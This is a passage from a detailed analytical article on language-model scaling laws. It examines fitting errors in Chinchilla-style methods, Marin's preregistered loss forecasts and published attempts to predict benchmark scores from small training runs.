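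The error is small with Chinchilla's published exponents. The web version of *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* gives worked examples that extrapolate to 10^24 FLOP. When the experiments use splits up to eight times above and below the best one, the parabolas give 3.92 trillion tokens, 2.9 percent below the true optimum of 4.04 trillion. When the splits go up to only twice the best one, the error is 0.3 percent. If one exponent is three times the other, as in some studies of data other than text, the error at the wider range grows to 14 percent. Each parabola's lowest point is off by the same factor at every budget, so the method still gives the right exponent and the error doesn't grow with extrapolation.

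The choice of which models to train causes a second error. Researchers don't know the best size in advance, so they often train more models on one side of it than the other. The exponent is again unaffected if they miss by the same factor at every budget, but if they miss by more at larger budgets, the exponent is wrong and the error grows the further they extrapolate. The published curves from DeepMind, DeepSeek and Meta all seem to show this uneven sampling.

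The group tested how much this mattered for Llama 3 by recovering Meta's data points from the published chart. Their parabola fit gave a token exponent of 0.5368, matching Meta's 0.537. They then fitted the full loss formula to the same points and found that the parabola fit had overestimated the optimal number of tokens by about 60 percent. By that formula, Meta's split of compute between parameters and tokens wasted 6.5 percent of the training compute. The implied optimum is about 10 trillion tokens for a model of around 600 billion parameters, or 17 tokens per parameter, close to Chinchilla's ratio.

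Most of the 6.5 percent came from Meta's real data, in which some budgets had points too far to one side of the minimum and others had curves too flat to locate a minimum. When the group removed those points and budgets, the parabolas and the full formula gave almost the same answer. The noise-free error in the paper's opening argument explains little of the 6.5 percent. When the group simulated Meta's experiment with clean data and deliberately drifting samples, the waste was only 0.2 percent, because the two exponents in the formula fitted to Llama 3 are nearly equal.

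The estimate is also uncertain. The 90 percent interval for the cost runs from $412,000 to $2.9 million, or about 2 to 13 percent of the compute. The central figure of $1.4 million looks too low for 6.5 percent of the compute. At the processor speeds Meta reports, adjusted to the group's assumption of 50 percent utilisation, the wasted compute is about 1.4 million processor-hours, which would cost $2.8 million at the group's price of $2 an hour. Nobody has trained the model with 600 billion parameters, so the waste is calculated from the gap between two fitted curves rather than measured.

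Uneven sampling could also account for a good part of the differences in exponent that DeepSeek's claim about data quality rests on, though the unevenness would have had to vary between the datasets. If Meta's two fits agree in the middle of the experimental range, a 60 percent error in tokens at the flagship's scale means an exponent about 0.04 too high. The gaps between DeepSeek's three successive exponents are 0.05 and 0.07.

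### A more reliable way to fit the formula

The group instead proposes fitting the whole formula in two stages. Many researchers avoid a direct fit because a search for five constants at once can go wrong, as DeepMind's own search did when it stopped early. If α and β are known, ordinary linear regression gives the best values of E, A and B, so the computer has to search over only two numbers. It tries a grid of values for α and β, solves for the other three constants at each point, and refines the best candidate.

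Searching for two constants is much easier than searching for five. In one example, the condition number, which Kricheli's group also used, was about 350 billion for five constants and 11 for two. In 9,216 simulated experiments with noise and uneven sampling, the worst error in the model-size exponent was 716 percent for parabolas and 34 percent for the new method. DeepMind's original procedure, done carefully, had a worst error of 44 percent, so most of the benefit comes from not using parabolas. Even in simulations that suited parabolas perfectly, their estimates had about eight times the variance.

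The group generated all this simulated data from the Chinchilla formula, so the tests measure how well each method recovers the constants when the formula is true, but not whether it is true for language models. Even with a better search, researchers still have to decide which runs to include. The new method gives a model-size exponent of 0.57 on 217 of the runs recovered from the Chinchilla paper, all below 10^21 FLOP, while Besiroglu's group got 0.51 from 240 runs. Other ways of fitting the 217 runs gave 0.56 or 0.57, so the choice of runs probably explains most of the difference.

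### Meta's forecast of a benchmark score

Meta also published a forecast of its flagship model's accuracy on one benchmark, ARC Challenge, which consists of multiple-choice science questions from school exams. Accuracy on a test like this is hard to extrapolate directly because small models do little better than guessing, so Meta split the forecast into two steps.

Meta first measured each model's loss on the correct answers alone. It fitted a straight line to this loss against training compute, using the best models from its scaling experiments, and extended the line from 10^22 to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. To convert the predicted loss into an expected accuracy, it fitted an S-shaped curve of accuracy against loss, which levels off near guessing and near a perfect score. Meta fitted this curve to results from the same small models and the older Llama 2 family.

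Meta describes the forecast as "quite accurate" and says it slightly underestimated the flagship model's performance, but does not quantify the error in the text. The forecast supports OpenAI's claim that some benchmark scores are predictable, and it comes from a rival that disclosed its model sizes and compute. However, it is weaker evidence than its extrapolation over almost four orders of magnitude suggests.

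The curve that converts loss into accuracy required much less extrapolation than the first step because it used Llama 2 models, the largest of which had about a fiftieth of the flagship's compute. However, Llama 2 had a different tokenizer and training mix, which could have shifted the curve in either direction.

ARC Challenge was also nearly solved. After post-training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 83.4 percent, the 70-billion-parameter model 94.8 and the flagship 96.9. Near the top of an S-shaped curve, a large error in the predicted loss changes the predicted accuracy very little, so even a poor extrapolation would have been within a few points of the actual score. A benchmark on which the flagship scored around 50 percent would have been a much harder test. Meta also tested the flagship on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where it scored 51.1 percent, but Meta's account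 of the method shows results only for ARC Challenge.

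## Forecasts published before the result: the Marin project

Before a large training run, the Marin project posts the loss it expects on a public page, and it then streams the training logs live. OpenAI, Cerebras, DeepSeek and Meta all published their scaling forecasts together with the results, so readers have to trust that those forecasts came first. David Hall and Percy Liang started Marin at Stanford University in 2024, and its ten full-time staff now work for Open Athena, a non-profit.

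### What registration prevents

Anyone who fits a curve to finished runs has to choose a formula and decide which runs to include and what counts as a close match. These choices can greatly change the result, as with Zhao and Ren's exponent for the Chinchilla data, which depended heavily on whether they kept a few poor runs. Publishing a forecast before training ends prevents an analyst from keeping, perhaps without noticing, whichever version comes closest to the large model's known loss.

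Error bars are a poor substitute for testing a forecast with a larger run. In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi argue that the usual confidence intervals assume a correct formula and normally distributed errors, and that both assumptions fail when a curve is extended to larger budgets. In their simulation on data resembling Pythia's, standard intervals contained the true value less often than they should have. Such an interval measures how far the small runs scatter around the curve, so it can't account for a bend that appears only in larger runs.

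Registration has limits too. A team that knows its target can still adjust the training run after registering the forecast. The result also depends on the scaling law, the training recipe and the execution together, so a forecast may miss because the learning rate was wrong even though the law is fine, or succeed because two errors cancelled, as they did in Porian's copy of Kaplan's experiment. And if the forecast has no stated tolerance, the team can decide afterwards what counts as success.

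### Delphi

Marin released Delphi, a suite of models for studying scaling, in May 2026. Marin says the suite consists of the models, a recipe that turns a compute budget into a full set of training settings, and a scaling law that predicts the larger models from the smaller ones. The budgets start at 3 × 10^18 FLOP. Marin fitted the law to IsoFLOP experiments and held out the models it trained at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP.

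The recipe avoids several of the faults that Porian's group found in Kaplan's small runs. Warmup takes the first 10 percent of every run instead of a fixed number of tokens, and the learning rate falls to zero over the last 20 percent. Larger runs use larger batches. One of the models trained with 3 × 10^20 FLOP took about 53,000 steps of 131,000 tokens each, so it had plenty of updates, unlike Kaplan's small models. Marin's figures for the largest model work out to about 75,000 steps of 8.4 million tokens each.

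Marin also adjusts the learning rate by a rule instead of tuning it again at each size. The rules are in the spirit of those in *Tensor Programs V*, with an added correction for longer runs:

correction = (T₀/T)^0.3

Here T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion, the length of the reference run. The correction is 0.74 for the small model above, with 7 billion tokens, and 0.19 for the largest, with 628 billion. The optimiser holds the overall size of each main weight matrix at its starting value, so there is no need for weight decay, a setting that normally keeps weights from growing. Marin therefore has one fewer setting to carry from small models to large ones.

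The registered forecast was for the largest model, which has 25 billion parameters and was trained on about 25 tokens per parameter. Its final loss came within 0.2 percent of the prediction. The forecast extrapolated compute by a factor of about 300, so the largest budget in the fit was around 3 × 10^20 FLOP.

The Marin result is the best public evidence so far for the developers' first claim, that small runs can predict the loss of large ones. Cerebras reported a similarly small error, but over a much shorter extrapolation. OpenAI extrapolated much further for GPT-4 but withheld its measurements.

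The held-out models at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP make the evidence more useful to outsiders, because if the scaling law's predictions become inaccurate, the errors should start to appear before 10^23. These models could also have made the forecast easier. If the team had seen their results before it registered the final number, it would have known that the law held at a tenth of the target compute, and it would have been extrapolating by a factor of 10 rather than 300.

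Some of the precision may be luck, because repeated runs of Cerebras's small models varied by more than Delphi's error, though larger models may vary less. Marin trained held-out models from several random starting points and released them, so outsiders can measure the variation in Delphi directly.

### How much compute an error in loss represents

Most of a large model's loss is irreducible, so a small percentage error can conceal a substantial error about what the extra compute bought. The Chinchilla formula gives a way to convert one into the other. If a developer chooses the best split between parameters and tokens at every budget, the reducible loss r shrinks in proportion to C^−γ, where

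γ = αβ/(α+β)

A small proportional change in compute, Δ ln C, then changes the loss by γr times that amount. Turning this around gives the compute equivalent of an error ΔL in the loss:

Δ ln C ≈ ΔL/(γr)

With the constants from Besiroglu's refit, γ is 0.178. At 10^23 FLOP the formula gives a loss of 2.03, of which 0.215 is reducible. A forecast error of 0.2 percent is 0.0041 in loss, so Δ ln C is 0.0041/(0.178 × 0.215), or about 0.11. This is equivalent to misjudging the compute by about 11 percent. An error of 1 percent gives a Δ ln C of 0.53, which is equivalent to misjudging the compute by a factor of 1.7 (e^0.53) in either direction.

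These figures are only illustrative, because Marin measures loss on different text with a different tokenizer. But they show that forecasting loss to within 0.2 percent is a much greater achievement than forecasting it to within 1 percent. As models grow, less of the loss is reducible, so the same percentage error in loss corresponds to a larger error in compute. At 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a 1 percent error in loss is equivalent to a factor of about 2.5 in compute.

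Both forecasts look better when compared with a naive forecast of no improvement. On the same formula, loss falls from 2.41 to 2.03 when compute grows 300-fold to 10^23 FLOP, so the naive forecast would be wrong by 19 percent. An error of 0.2 percent is about a hundredth of the improvement, and an error of 1 percent is about a twentieth. Even the looser forecast would therefore get most of the improvement right, but it would be too imprecise for choosing between two designs that differ by 30 or 40 percent in efficiency.

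### Delphi's benchmark forecasts

Marin used the same models to forecast scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K (a set of school-level arithmetic word problems). It followed the same two steps as Meta. For multiple-choice questions, it extrapolated the probability a model gives to each answer.

According to Marin, benchmark scores stay near chance below about 10^21 FLOP even while the underlying probabilities improve. Every run in the Delphi fit was below that level, so the small models provide almost no information about the second step, which converts probabilities into scores. Marin had to fit the S-shaped curve for that step to other developers' models. The benchmark forecasts therefore depend on how those models convert probabilities into scores, which may differ from how Delphi's do. The 0.2 percent result applies to loss, not to the benchmark forecasts.

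### Two mixture-of-experts runs

Delphi's models are dense, so they use all their parameters for every token. Marin then moved to mixture-of-experts models, the first large one of which has 129 billion parameters, with 16 billion active for any one token. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, gave the preregistered forecast of its loss as 2.252. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reported that it finished within 1 percent of the forecast, which puts its final loss between about 2.23 and 2.27.

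The second model, Snowball, has 67 billion parameters, of which 2 billion are active. Dial (2026) wrote in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that both models came within 1 percent of their loss targets and had no loss spikes (sudden jumps in the loss during training).

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Difference from forecast or target |
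|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Delphi model | 25 billion | 25 billion | 628 billion | 25 | 1 × 10^23 | within 0.2% |
| 129B-A16B | 129 billion | 16 billion | 1 trillion | about 60 | 1 × 10^23 | within 1% |
| Snowball | 67 billion | 2 billion | 10 trillion | 5,000 | 1.2 × 10^23 | within 1% |

The three runs differ in design and amount of data but used nearly the same compute, so they provide little evidence about whether forecasts get worse with scale. Snowball is the most unusual, since it was trained on 200 times as many tokens per active parameter as the largest Delphi model. A loss close to target for Snowball suggests that the method still works when a developer trains a small model for much longer than is compute-optimal.

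But "within 1 percent" is a loose standard. If the Chinchilla conversion is roughly right for these models, the 129-billion-parameter model could have performed as if it had been trained with 70 percent more compute, or 40 percent less, and still have met it. A forecast with this margin can still support Marin's claim that the new design beats Delphi's, because the claimed saving is a factor of 6.7 in theory, but it is less precise than Delphi's own forecast.

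During training, Snowball's data mixture also changed, and its context, the amount of text the model can handle at once, grew from about 8,000 to 65,000 tokens. Dial's chart of its loss marks both changes. He warned that its training loss isn't comparable with that of the 129-billion-parameter model because Snowball's data contained more code, which is easier to predict. Outsiders should be able to investigate such effects because, according to *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026), everything needed to reproduce Snowball is public.

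### The 535-billion-parameter run

Marin's largest run began in August 2026. The model has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and Marin trained it on 18 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, the run takes about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 25 times the compute of the earlier runs, about four times Chinchilla's, and a fifteenth of Llama 3's.

Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a public forecast of the model's score on Paloma, which measures loss on held-out text from many sources. The team derived the forecast from runs 300 times smaller than the full run, so the largest of them used about 8 × 10^21 FLOP. Three runs of that size would have used 1 percent as much compute as the full run. Hall listed these scaling runs among the team's work before launch, and the forecast was public by 2 September,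 two months before training ended.

The extrapolation was probably smaller than a factor of 300 suggests. The team had already trained two mixture-of-experts models with about a twentieth of the compute, and Dial wrote that their stability influenced the new design. The forecast may have used only the small runs, but the people making it knew how similar models had behaved at a much larger scale.

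Pretraining finished on 5 November, almost four weeks before the date in the launch announcement. Two months earlier, about two weeks into the run, Hall had written that the model was "lining up with our predictions". This was encouraging, but much of the training remained, and Marin's schedule lowers the learning rate steadily until the end, which usually reduces the loss further. Neither Hall's remark nor the run's completion shows how close the final Paloma score came to the forecast, so this evidence isn't enough to count the forecast as a success or a failure.

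Even an exact match would be hard to interpret, because the team changed the run while it was under way. Dial's chart marks an update to the data mix, a second phase of the mix, two context extensions and a change in how the chips exchange data. Open Athena had said in advance that the team would keep improving the model, and that the forecast was therefore a lower bound on performance, which means an upper bound on Paloma loss, since lower loss is better.

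A limit of this kind is a weaker test than a point forecast. A final loss above the limit would count against the law, the changes or both. A final loss below it could mean that the law was accurate and the changes helped, or that the law was too pessimistic and the changes did nothing. For example, a result 1 percent better than the forecast would be equivalent to using about 2.5 times as much compute on the Chinchilla conversion, but the final loss alone couldn't show whether the difference came from better data or from an error in the extrapolation.

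Using Paloma helps a little because the test text stays the same when the training mix changes, which avoids the problem Dial described with Snowball's training loss. But the mix still affects what the model learns. More code and agentic data, for example, might improve the model's programming but slightly raise its loss on ordinary prose, so a change the team considers an improvement could make the forecast look too optimistic.

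The team could have kept the test valid by registering a new forecast at each change, using small runs that went through the same change. Because Marin releases its training checkpoints, outsiders could resume from one saved just before the data update, continue with the old mix, and compare the resulting curve with the original run's. That would measure the update's effect over a short stretch of training, with far less compute than a second full run.

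### Whether failures are visible

Marin has publicly documented an earlier recipe that scaled badly. After its first model matched Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on most tests, the project trained one with 32 billion parameters. Hall admits that the team more or less guessed the training settings. According to Marin's retrospective on that run, training went as expected for about 70,000 steps, except that loss spikes were much more frequent than before. The team had to change the architecture partway through the run.

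According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), the spikes then vanished, and the model returned to its expected path within about 10 billion tokens. The last phase of training also went wrong, because stored maths data was contaminated and a flaw in how the team shuffled the training text shifted the loss. The team cleaned the data, replaced the shuffling method and repeated the phase. A closed developer could have left out these problems and described only the final model.

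Dial gives examples from the preparation of the 535-billion-parameter run. In a small test model, one way of training the input embeddings looked fine at the chosen learning rate, where the largest spike in the gradient, which determines the size of each update, was about 6 times the median. At a learning rate 1.2 times higher, the largest spike was about 60 times the median, and at 1.4 times higher, about 700 times. The team considered this safety margin too narrow and changed the method. In another case, leaving out a penalty on very large output values caused no problems until the team trained models on unusually many tokens, when the loss rose sharply. A smooth curve fitted to the ordinary small runs would not have predicted either problem.

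These are failures of recipes, though, and they don't show how often Marin's registered forecasts miss. The project's list of findings, *Selected Experiment Reports*, includes unresolved questions as well as conclusions, but it is only a selection. Once the team has posted a forecast and started streaming a run, it can't easily hide the result, but it can still give more publicity to good results. To find the full success rate, an outsider would have to work through the public issue tracker.

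Three results within 1 percent also don't establish a high success rate. A forecaster who came that close 80 percent of the time would manage three in a row about half the time, and one with a success rate of 50 percent would do it one time in eight.

Dial explains that registering a forecast is only meaningful if the team has "an architecture that we have confidence will scale predictably", and that a design far from the earlier ones would have needed a larger advantage to justify losing the evidence about stability. This caution was sensible for a small team with a deadline and borrowed chips, but it means that Marin's record shows how well careful people can forecast a conservative design. A company that tries a newer design at full scale may forecast less accurately.

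### How independent Marin is

Marin publishes its code, data recipes and logs, and has no closed model to sell or secret scaling law to defend. The public data behind Delphi's charts include a link to the training log for each point. Outsiders can therefore refit the law with different choices and see whether the forecast still holds, without having to recover the losses from the colours of a chart.

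Marin depends on donors with an interest in larger training runs. Google donated the chips for the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models, and a foundation set up by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori paid for the compute behind the 535-billion-parameter run. Google and Nvidia both make AI chips and gain if their customers believe that more compute reliably produces better models. Nothing suggests that the donors influenced the forecasts, and the live logs would make that difficult. But Marin's interests are closer to the developers' than an academic critic's would be, and the project also needs successful runs to attract the next donation.

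The shared recipes may be more important. Delphi uses the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen 3, the tokenizer of Llama 3 and a training mix that includes Nemotron-CC, a web dataset from Nvidia. Companies had already tested these at scale, so Delphi started from components known to work well in large models. Its success supports the general claim that a well-tuned recipe scales predictably, but it is weaker evidence about any particular closed model, whose developer may have used a different recipe and tuned it less carefully.

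In all these cases, the people who made the forecast also trained the model. A separate group, with no control over the training, could use the same public small runs to predict the result of Marin's next large run, and register that prediction before seeing Marin's forecast. If the two forecasts disagreed, the result would show which way of fitting the curve was better.

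## Predicting benchmark scores from small runs and released models

Marin could forecast Delphi's loss from its own small runs, but it needed other developers' models to convert probabilities into benchmark scores. That conversion can be wrong even when the loss forecast is accurate. A lower loss means a model gives more probability to the right text on average, but a benchmark usually records only whether the final answer was right.

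### How steady progress can look sudden

Consider a problem with ten steps that earns a mark only if every step is right. Suppose the steps are equally hard and independent, and the model gets each one right with probability p. Its loss per step is −ln p, and its expected score is

p^10 = e^(−10 × loss per step)

Suppose also that each tenfold increase in training compute halves the loss per step.

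| Training compute | Loss per step | One step right | All ten steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.80 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 10× | 0.40 | 67% | 2% |
| 100× | 0.20 | 82% | 14% |
| 1,000× | 0.10 | 90% | 37% |
| 10,000× | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

On a benchmark of 100 such problems, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero and the next would solve about two. A researcher with only these two models would see almost no progress, although the chance of getting a step right had risen from 45 to 67 percent. Real models can notice and correct their mistakes, and real steps vary in difficulty, so the numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

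Taking logarithms solves part of the problem. In the example, the negative logarithm of the score halves with every tenfold increase in compute, so it forms a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes. OpenAI used a similar measure when it forecast GPT-4's average log pass rate on HumanEval. But a score of zero has no logarithm, so the method only works on problems that small models solve at least occasionally.

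Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict for a different reason. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traced the difficulty to the probabilities a model gives the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. If it splits the other 0.6 evenly among the wrong answers, it gets the question right. If it gives 0.5 to one of them, it gets the question wrong. The loss on the right answer is the same in both cases. A larger model may also give the right answer a higher probability and still get the question wrong, because it gives one wrong answer an even higher probability.

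The group tested five families of open models, including Pythia, Cerebras-GPT and OLMo, on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the models' scores correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, the school science test that Meta used for its Llama 3 forecast, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions. When they divided the right answer's probability by the total for all the available answers, the share of questions above 0.75 fell to about 40 percent. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further, and the Brier score, which gives partial credit for confidence in the right answer, did not restore it.

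Some of the weakening at the last stage comes from marking answers only as right or wrong. Even if every model below a certain size gets a question wrong and every larger one gets it right, the rank correlation between the mark and compute can't exceed about 0.87, and it falls below 0.75 if the switch comes in the first or last quarter of the series. This doesn't explain the drop from 90 to 40 percent, which happened before any marking. The correlations also don't show how large forecast errors would be, because Schaeffer and colleagues did not forecast the scores of any larger model.

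They suggested also forecasting the probability of every wrong answer to each question. They found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together as compute increases, but for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude. Whether anyone can extrapolate such curves remains open.

### An average over 17 tests

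Researchers who train their own series of models can measure forecast errors directly. In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three public datasets of web text and other material. They varied the ratio of training tokens to parameters from 5 to 640.

They first fitted a loss formula to five small models. The formula predicted the loss of two much larger runs to within 0.7 percent, and fitting it took about 300 times less compute than the largest run. One of the two runs trained a compute-optimal model with 6.9 billion parameters. The other trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 900 billion tokens, or 640 tokens per parameter.

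They then related the loss L to the average share of wrong answers on 17 benchmarks:

Err(L) = ε − k × e^(−γL)

Here ε is the error rate of a very poor model, and k and γ set how quickly errors fall as the loss improves. This step needed an additional 1.4-billion-parameter model, so the whole forecast used only about 20 times less compute than training the 6.9-billion-parameter model. For models trained on RedPajama, one of the public datasets, the predicted average error rate was within 0.05 percent of the actual rate. Without the extra model, the forecast was off by 10.64 percent. The forecast for the 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens was off by 3.6 percent.

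The prediction errors for individual benchmarks were much larger. The table shows them for the 6.9-billion-parameter models, as a percentage of the actual error rate. For a model that gets 40 percent of questions wrong, a prediction error of 25 percent is 10 percentage points.

| Training data | ARC Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
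| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.94% |

Averages are easier to forecast because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the forecasts for 17 benchmarks had independent errors of 5 points each, the error in their average would typically be 5/√17, or 1.2 points. The 0.05 percent error was probably luck, since the same method missed by almost 3 percent on RefinedWeb. A forecast within a point or two would still help a developer judge whether a training recipe is generally improving, but not how well the model will handle a particular task.

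### The OLMo ladder

Ai2 took on the harder problem of forecasting scores on individual benchmarks. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, using four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of data for each size. They used the ladder to forecast the scores of two OLMo 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, after the main stage of pretraining. Training the whole ladder took 3.2 percent as much compute as training the smaller target and 1.3 percent as much as training the larger. The targets used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest model in the ladder.

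The group followed the same two steps as Meta, but used the Chinchilla formula to predict the loss on the correct answers from model size and data rather than from compute alone. They also tried using loss on ordinary web text from C4 instead of loss on the answers. The table gives the errors in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Questions | 7B, answer loss | 13B, answer loss | 7B, web-text loss | 13B, web-text loss |
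|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| ARC Easy | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
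| ARC Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 |

The forecasts based on answer loss were within about 2 points on four benchmarks and missed by 3 to 11 points on the other four. The large errors on the two ARC tests probably come from the first step. According to the fitted formula for ARC Challenge, increasing the model from 1.3 to 7 billion parameters would lower the loss by only about 0.03, compared with 0.10 on MMLU. The actual model did better than predicted. Four model sizes are not many for estimating how loss depends on size, and an error in that estimate grows when the target is five or ten times larger than the largest model in the fit.

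Web-text loss would have given much better forecasts for ARC, and it also gives a lower average error over the eight benchmarks for both models. Bhagia and colleagues still recommend answer loss because it did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have by far the most questions and therefore the least noise. Their reasoning is sensible, but a forecaster who picked the better measure for each benchmark after seeing the results would appear far more accurate than one who had to pick beforehand. A published forecast therefore needs to specify the measure as well as the expected score.

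The group also tried a measure that accounts for wrong answers, similar to the one Schaeffer's group had proposed. It predicted accuracy better when the large model's actual loss was known, with an average error of 2.75 percent instead of 3.6. But the complete forecasts were worse, with errors of 9 and 10 points on MMLU, because the measure varies over such a narrow range that a small error in forecasting it causes a large error in predicted accuracy. On PIQA, accuracy rises from chance to 83 percent as the measure falls from 0.69 to 0.65.

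Bhagia and colleagues looked for a way to identify unpredictable benchmarks in advance. They measured how much the loss of their largest ladder model fluctuated over its last ten checkpoints. Across ten benchmarks, this fluctuation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error in the second step of the forecast. The result depends heavily on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Without WinoGrande, the correlation calculated from the published numbers is only about 0.33. Large fluctuations are a good reason for caution, but a forecast can still be poor when the fluctuations are small.

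### The same questions in another format

The ladder's success on MMLU depends on the question format. The group scored the full text of each possible answer separately and took the one with the lowest loss as the model's choice. In the more familiar format, the model is shown all the options and replies with a letter. Small models do no better than chance in this format, apparently because they haven't learned to connect a letter with an answer. That ability appears only at several billion parameters.

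When the two large models answered with letters, each one's accuracy began to rise rapidly from chance level at nearly the same point in its training on every benchmark. The rise began after about 70,000 steps for the 7-billion-parameter model and about 20,000 for the 13-billion-parameter model. Given their batch sizes, these points correspond to about 1.2 × 10^22 and 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. With only two models, the agreement may be a coincidence. The ladder could not have predicted the rise, because its largest run used about a sixth of that compute.

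The group forecast the large models' final MMLU scores in the letter format to within half a point, but only by using checkpoints from the first half of one model's training and the first quarter of the other's. Because the method needs checkpoints from the large run, it can help developers decide whether to continue that run but not whether to start it.

### Fitting accuracy directly

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left out the intermediate loss. The group, from Apple, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens. For models with 20 tokens per parameter, they fitted accuracy Q to training compute C:

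−log Q = A/C^α

This is the same pattern as in the ten-step example. On multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that random guessing scores zero. The law has only two constants for each benchmark, A and α, and assumes that a model with unlimited compute would answer everything correctly. An extended version allows for mislabelled questions.

They fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points, with errors of 0.7 points on ARC Challenge, 1.7 on HumanEval and 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The HumanEval result independently supports OpenAI's claim that coding scores are predictable, although OpenAI extrapolated to at least 1,000 times as much compute.

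Apple's group also left out the most difficult part of each curve, dropping runs that scored less than 5 points above chance because their results were noisy. The law can therefore describe how accuracy rises once a model has some ability, but the test doesn't show whether the law can predict when that ability will appear. Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolation is reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs from task to task.

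Apple and Ai2 disagree about whether to include the intermediate step. In Apple's comparison, the direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, and two versions of the two-step method had errors of 4.4 and 4.7. Ai2 found the opposite, and its one-step predictions of accuracy were off by more than 30 points on average. Much of the difference probably comes from how many constants each group fitted and how many runs it used. Ai2 fitted seven constants to 16 finished models, and for CommonsenseQA the resulting formula did not depend on model size. Apple fitted two constants to dozens of runs that all had the same ratio of tokens to parameters. This can't be the whole explanation, because a direct curve with six constants also beat the two-step method on Apple's data. Apple has released its losses and scores, so outsiders can test other explanations.

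### What the 39 percent figure measures

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion using the data that Gadre's group had released. They plotted performance against loss for all 46 benchmarks in the collection, not only the 17 in the average. On 18 benchmarks (39 percent), performance improved along a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the rest, it got worse with scale, rose and then fell, varied too much, showed no trend or improved in a sudden jump.

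The 39 percent figure depends on a strict definition of predictable scaling. Lourie and colleagues sorted the benchmarks by the shape of their curves and set no numerical limit on how far results could depart from the line. They also counted S-shaped curves as failures because these are hard to extrapolate. Meta and Ai2 both used S-shaped curves to make forecasts, and some of those forecasts were accurate. The figure therefore covers only benchmarks that follow one simple pattern in one collection of models, and a careful forecaster may be able to predict a larger share.

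The choice of benchmarks explains more of the apparent conflict. Gadre's group included a benchmark in its average only if at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance. This excluded tests on which small models showed no ability, where sudden jumps and missing trends are most likely. The group says that adding harder benchmarks such as MMLU does not invalidate its results. But a developer may need to predict abilities that small models don't yet have.

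Averaging explains some of the remaining disagreement. CommonsenseQA was one of the 17 benchmarks in the average, yet in the same data its score rose and fell as loss improved. The average was therefore predictable even though at least one benchmark in it was not. Both groups could be right about the same models, though Gadre's prediction errors on single benchmarks support the more pessimistic view.

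Lourie and colleagues also found that details of an experiment can change the trend. CommonsenseQA scaled smoothly in DataDecide, Ai2's collection of small models, where the test had a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in DataDecide but a clearer one in Gadre's data, probably because Gadre's models covered a wider range of losses. On a conversational question-answering test, the ranking of two training datasets reversed when the group measured loss on code instead of web text. One commonly used version of Social IQa had incorrect answers marked as right, so an irregular curve may sometimes reflect a fault in the test.

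Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), cited in Lourie and colleagues' 2026 paper on small-scale experiments, found that pretraining loss corresponds to ability as long as the training data stay the same, even when the architecture, training settings or tokenizer change. Apple's experiments show how much the data can matter. When the group trained the same kind of model on C4 alone, without added mathematics and code, the model's scores on mathematics and coding tests stayed at chance, although general question answering still improved with compute.

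### Patterns across public models

Researchers can also look for patterns in models that other people have already trained. This costs almost nothing and covers a far wider range of designs than any one group could train, but the researchers can't control how the models differ.

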